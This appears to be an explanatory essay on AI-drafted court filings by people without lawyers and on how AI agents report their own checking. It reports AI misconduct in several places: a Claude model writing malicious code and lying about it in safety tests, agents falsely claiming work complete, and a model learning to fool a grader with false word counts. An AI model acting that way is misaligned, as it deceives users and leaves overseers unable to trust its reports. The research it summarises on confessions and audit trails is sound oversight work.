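Comparing AI with a lawyer can be unfair, because many people who use AI for legal work could never have hired one. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analysed Charlotin's database and wrote that legal representation in the United States is "unaffordable for most people". Pfefferkorn is not surprised that they turn to free or cheap AI tools, but considers it a scandal that the tools have "betrayed" so many of them. Charlotin, who has catalogued more of these failures than almost anyone, told Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that AI has still boosted access to justice.

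A rough calculation suggests that filing a case with AI's help can be worthwhile even when the chance of winning is small. Filing in a US federal court costs $405. Suppose somebody has a $10,000 claim, can't afford a lawyer, and would give up without AI. Leaving aside time and the risk of penalties, filing is worthwhile on average if it brings more than about a 4% chance of recovering the money. A lawyer might offer far better odds, but this person's only alternative is to give up the claim.

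However, people without a lawyer sometimes have alternatives to AI. Many US federal courts have self-help centres, and the court system publishes standard forms for common complaints. Judges must read self-represented people's papers charitably. In federal court, a person with a simple dispute may do better to fill in the form with a plain account of what happened than to file a longer document with citations they haven't checked.

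These papers also make work for other people. An opponent may pay a lawyer to search for decisions that don't exist, and courts have more to read. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted the entries added to federal court records during the first 180 days of self-represented people's cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the number per court was 158% above its average before modern chatbots, because there were more cases and more entries in each.

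### Whether people do better with AI

For about two decades, people without a lawyer brought roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that this share had risen to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI-text detector on a sample of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The sample included some complaints by lawyers. The detector flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

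More people are reaching court, but the mix of results has hardly changed. These are the outcomes of self-represented people's cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before modern chatbots | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented person lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented person won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

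Although the percentages held steady, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. More people may therefore be getting something from a lawsuit, though the records don't include the amounts they received. If AI had mainly encouraged hopeless cases, the share dismissed would probably have risen more. Levy nevertheless told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it was "sort of unclear" whether people were getting greater access to justice in substance.

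The increase may also have other causes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's study can't prove AI is responsible. They acknowledge that they can't identify a causal effect, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to separate complaints that people had probably drafted with AI from the rest. The study covers civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal laws. It scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing, which are sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. The main comparison uses complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and written freely, without a court form:

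| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, but chance would rarely produce the differences in the other rows. Flagged complaints looked better supported but were dismissed more often. By these figures, 55% of all the completed cases ended in dismissal. A reader who sees the polish of AI writing in a complaint should raise the estimated chance of dismissal to 61%, so the polish is slight evidence against a sound case.

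That doesn't mean AI made the complaints worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to use it, perhaps because no lawyer would take their case. Flagged complaints also came more often from people who appeared in the sample for the first time (79% against 70%), and beginners may do worse with or without AI. The flag is sometimes wrong, since some people wrote this way before ChatGPT and others edit AI text until it no longer shows. The study also leaves out undecided cases, which include many recent ones.

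One possible reason for the poor results is that a litigant needs more than a good legal argument. A model can do well on a law exam, where the question supplies the relevant facts, but the tenant has to know which facts to mention, which court to use and when to reply. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that tests of legal reasoning therefore give people without lawyers too favourable an impression of AI. An agent could help by asking for the missing facts before drafting anything, which DoNotPay's chatbot did not do.

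Some of Cohen-Sasson's figures complicate the argument that AI mainly serves people who had no alternative. Courts can excuse poor plaintiffs from paying the $405 filing fee in advance. The share of self-represented plaintiffs excused in this way fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that the growth in self-represented filings doesn't come mainly from the poorest people, though many people can afford the fee but not a lawyer. Still, there is no clear evidence that people are giving up lawyers they would otherwise have hired. Self-represented filings rose by 55%, while filings by people with lawyers fell by only 3%.

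Both studies compare people who went to court only with each other. The argument from lack of alternatives is about people who would have filed nothing without AI, and court records can't show what would have happened to them if they hadn't filed. A better test would offer an AI drafting tool to a random half of a group of people with legal disputes, then follow the whole group, including those who never file.

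## What agents should disclose about their own checking

The record of an agent's work often contains what its user most needs to know, such as whether the agent opened a court decision before citing it, which of 519 planning files it read, and whether it tried to open the shop's customer list as a stranger would. Most users see only the final report, so they learn these things only if the agent includes them there.

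Developers have written rules relevant to how agents report their own checking, and researchers have proposed ways to make these reports more truthful. More information helps only if people make better decisions with it, and two groups of researchers have tested whether they do.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version lists several ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025).

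OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two more changes. In September 2025, the company added principles for agents, including one to minimise irreversible actions and disclose them, so an agent that deleted a live database would have to tell the user. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The shop owner needs to know what the agent skipped on a particular job, and a model can leave that out while still being clear about its general limits.

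Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith). When priorities conflict, the document generally ranks being ethical, which includes being honest, above being helpful. Under the constitution, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive", according to Semafor's *Anthropic OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*. An agent that knowingly claims to have read a file it never opened breaks that rule. Failing to mention the unopened file can also deceive, if the user will assume that the agent read everything. But an agent that wrongly believes its work is correct can say so without lying.

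Models don't always follow such rules. Semafor reports that in safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model wrote malicious code, tried to get a developer to add it to a project, and then lied, saying it had been an innocent mistake. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and promise to be open about this in places such as system cards, which describe developers' tests of a model.

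Some system cards now cover overclaims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that one card reports that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

Figures on this subject are easy to misread. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That is a share of misbehavior, not of all reports, so it doesn't show how often a report is false. If one session in a hundred contained an episode, about one in 440 would contain a false self-report, but if half of them did, it would be about one in nine. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s when OpenAI measured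 how well they follow the Model Spec as a whole, but an average over all the rules can hide frequent violations of one of them.

A user would learn more from the share of an agent's "finished" reports that are false, measured on jobs as long as the user's. OverclaimBench measures something closer to this. When agents in that benchmark left a review incomplete, they still claimed it was complete more than half the time.

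### Confessions

One way to get more honest reports is to train a model to write them separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and a grader scores the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A further instruction asks the model for a confession about that answer.
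3. The model lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
4. A second grader scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgments are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. The score for the confession never affects the score for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a shortcut.

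In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The model would have hidden about 9% of its failures if it had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them.

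The method changes the incentives that can reward overclaiming. In the earlier calculation, an honest report of half-finished work scored only 0.5 because the grader also scored the work. A confession to the same shortfall can get nearly full marks. If it scores 0.9, lying has a higher expected score only if the grader catches fewer than one false claim in ten.

Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that confessing is easier than lying. A model that cheated on a test can show how it did so, and a grader can verify an admitted fault more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults. Even if false confessions are accepted half of the time, honesty is still the better strategy as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more often.

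OpenAI tested this argument by training the model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader by giving false word counts in its answers, and the grader caught fewer failures as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Almost all of the missing confessions came from genuine confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This greatly limits how much confessions can help a non-expert. The agent that left itself a note to add a password check later could confess that the check was missing, but an agent that never considered two customers booking the same slot at once wouldn't know there was anything to confess. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might give honest answers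 only to the questions people think to ask.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the argument probably holds today but predicts that it won't for long. If a model reports that everything is fine, checking that statement is as hard as checking the work itself. A shop owner already has this problem, because a confession that lists no faults could mean that the app is sound or that the agent missed a fault.

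The list of goals might help the owner more than the agent's verdicts on them, because a misread discount rule would show up in the list even if the agent reports that it met the goal. However, OpenAI's experiments measured whether confessions were accurate, not whether they helped users.

### Linking each claim to the record

A confession is still the model's own account. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, propose starting from the record of the agent's actions instead. Their system runs alongside an ordinary agent session and works in several steps:

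1. It copies the session's messages, commands and results without changing them.
2. An AI model groups related entries, such as a command and its output, and sorts the groups into phases such as inspecting, carrying out and validating the work.
3. Files, tables, charts and other products of the work get their own entries, which the reviewer can open.
4. The model adds labelled links between entries. They show, for example, that a command "produces" a file, that a change is "checked by" a test, or that a result "supports" a claim.
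5. A reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original record.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent had to add a function to a Python library that finds the shortest path through a series of points in a given order. Its first version passed its tests. The agent checked how the library handles missing points only after that, then added a safeguard and a test for it. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing test run. LEDGER separated the two stages and showed which behavior each test covered, so a reviewer could see how much the passing tests supported the claim that the work was complete.

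In the other session, the agent analyzed hourly air pollution. Its first script failed because it needed a package that wasn't installed, and LEDGER linked that failure to the repair and the successful second run. A reviewer could also trace the reported daily pattern to the chart and tables behind it, including one showing how much data was missing.

Step 1 is mechanical, but the AI model's groups and links are interpretations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they let reviewers check the original record. They did not test whether reviewers catch more mistakes with LEDGER than without it.

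Even a perfect set of links would not show that a method was sound. In the analyses of employee departures, a reviewer who didn't know about label leakage could have followed every link from the accuracy score and still accepted the score.

The same system could help a non-expert notice missing evidence. Suppose the booking agent's report makes three claims:

| Claim in the report | What the record contains |
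|---|---|
| Customers can book an appointment | One test booking, which appeared in the calendar |
| The app sends reminder emails | A test that composed an email but didn't send it |
| Customers' details are secure | Nothing |

The owner can ask about the last row without knowing how to code. The middle row is harder because the owner has to notice the difference between composing and sending. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions should highlight unsupported claims.

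### What people did with more information

The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues shows how much even incomplete disclosure can help. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions. The tasks were to decide whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

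Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each decision involved a new set of ten systems, of which three, six or nine were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems and one third of the bad ones. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, saw a second score for the quality of each system's training data. The two scores together always identified the good system.

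The accuracy score changed how often participants handed over decisions by no more than chance could explain. But they chose better systems, and in two of the three markets this clearly raised their earnings. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a high score was good, and dividing the extra coins by 30 gives the extra correct answers:

| Bad systems | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
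|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 70% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 40% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 10% | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

With nine bad systems, even the systems with a high score would be right only 34% of the time on average, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. People should therefore have answered every question themselves, but those without full information still left about a third of their decisions to a system.

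Full disclosure led to roughly three more correct answers per ten decisions than no disclosure. Yet participants who could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time used it for only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, or about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have trusted their own judgment too much, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI.

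The experiment's conditions favored disclosure because the researchers wrote the scores and made sure they were true. The scores also described whole systems, so an owner who knows that an agent gets 90% of apps right still doesn't know whether a particular app is right.

The oversight study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested information about a particular piece of work, in the form of a list of requirements and assumptions. The list barely improved people's judgments but made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. It may have saved some time, since people who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it, but with only 12 people that difference could be due to chance.

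In the two earlier studies in the same series, participants who saw such a list praised the assumptions in particular, and some used them to find errors. One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". For the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. A non-expert could have corrected that assumption if the agent had put it at the top of its report.

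### A standard for final reports

The following standard is a synthesis of the evidence from all the cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A final report should state five things:

| What the agent should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What it checked, and how it understood the request | The agent has tested the wrong discount rule |
| The method it used | A health check passed, but on the old version of the service |
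| Who did the checking | The agent's tests repeat the misreading in its code |
| What nobody has checked | The user takes silence to mean that all is well |
| One check the user can make, or the kind of expert to ask | The user learns of a gap but can't do anything about it |

Suppose an agent has built the booking app, made one test booking, and written and run 24 tests. It might report:

> Done! Your booking app is ready. Customers can book, cancel and get their loyalty discount, and all 24 tests pass.

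A better report on exactly the same work would be:

> Your booking app works in my tests, but I don't recommend opening it to customers yet. I haven't checked what happens when two people book the same slot at the same moment, or whether a stranger could read your customers' details. You can check the first by opening the app on two phones, choosing the same Saturday slot and pressing "Book" on both at once. Only one phone should show a confirmation. If both do, I need to know. For the second, I recommend asking someone who tests website security to try reading the customer list without signing in, before you store anyone's real details. I made one test booking, which appeared in the calendar, and wrote and ran 24 tests of bookings, cancellations and discounts. Nobody else has reviewed the app, and my tests may repeat my own misunderstandings. Customers get 10% off once they have made five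 bookings.

Perhaps nothing in the first report is overstated, since the tests did pass and the test booking did work. But it leaves the owner to work out what 24 passing tests mean, and evidence from BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc suggests they mean very little.

The second report lets the owner notice that the discount starts one booking too early. It also gives them a quick test for the double-booking risk, and they can tell the agent the result.

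Disclosure should not replace work that the agent could do itself. An agent that realises two bookings could happen at the same time can usually simulate them, and it should do so before it writes its report. Deng and colleagues found that some agents recognised code as insecure but delivered it anyway, often with a warning.

The best way to test the standard would be to give non-experts some apps with planted faults and some without, along with either a typical report or one that follows the standard. Researchers could count how many faulty apps people launched and how many sound ones they held back. The second count matters because people can catch more bad work by becoming suspicious of everything, as the translation experiments showed.

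### When the agent's account is wrong

An agent that makes false claims about its work can also make false claims about its checks. In OverclaimBench, agents touched every file in 32% of all runs, and in at most 37% of runs whose reports admitted no gap. An admitted gap is therefore worth taking seriously, but a report that admits none is only weak evidence that the agent touched every file.

The agent should write only part of the disclosure about its checking. Software can use the log to fill in which tests ran, on which version and with what result. A separate model can compare the remaining claims with the log, as FaithDetector does. LEDGER would let somebody with the right skills trace a disputed claim.

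The log won't include dangers that nobody considered. For common kinds of work, the company that makes the tool could have experts write a short list of dangers. For a booking app, these might include simultaneous bookings, failed payments and access by strangers. The agent would have to mark each one as checked or unchecked and point to the evidence. It could no longer omit a listed danger, but it could still mark one wrongly, and the list would be less useful for unusual jobs.

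The user's own check gives some protection even if everything else in the report is false. In the first oversight study, an agent's log recorded three items added to an online food order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the error. Similarly, a user with two phones can test for double booking, whatever the agent has written about its own tests.

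### Warnings that people will read

People often skip information that could help them. One participant in the oversight study noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another expected to check only some of the listed requirements in daily life but liked having the full list. The participants worked for a technology firm and knew that researchers were studying how they checked, so a busy shop owner may well read less.

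A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help people decide whether to accept a particular piece of work, because it appears in every report, whether the work is right or wrong. For a booking app, a statement that nobody has tested simultaneous bookings is more informative, since a report on a properly tested app would not contain it.

Developers have reasons to remove empty warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that an update to one of its chat models reduced unnecessary caveats. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to help people without hedging everything. An agent can meet these aims and the disclosure standard by mentioning only the gaps in its checking that could change what the user does next. For a private hobby app, it may not need to mention that it didn't test simultaneous bookings.

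The market experiment gives some support for keeping disclosure short, because people made good use of a single accuracy score even though it was incomplete. An agent's final report should therefore put the most important gap first and the passing tests further down. An owner who stops after two sentences of the better report will still know not to open the app yet.

### Who has to act

A company could also use disclosure to protect itself. If its agent reports that nobody tested an app's security, the company can blame the app's owner for publishing it. Lovable already puts that responsibility on its customers, and DoNotPay can comply with the order against it by promising less.

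Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person. "Consult a security expert" could become a phrase that an agent uses to protect itself rather than to help the user.

An agent should therefore match each serious gap with something the user can do about it. Huang and colleagues' model suggests that a specific test will help more than a vague request to be careful. If no such test exists, the agent should say what kind of expert to hire and what to ask for, which also makes it easier to get a quote. If the user can't afford an expert, the agent can reduce what is at stake, for example by building the app without accounts and storing only a first name and a time.

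The shop's customers are at risk too, but they don't see the agent's final report and can't tell whether the owner has read it. The company that runs the app builder could protect them by not publishing any app that stores personal details until somebody has tested whether strangers can access those details. This would delay some secure apps, but it wouldn't depend on the owner reading a warning.
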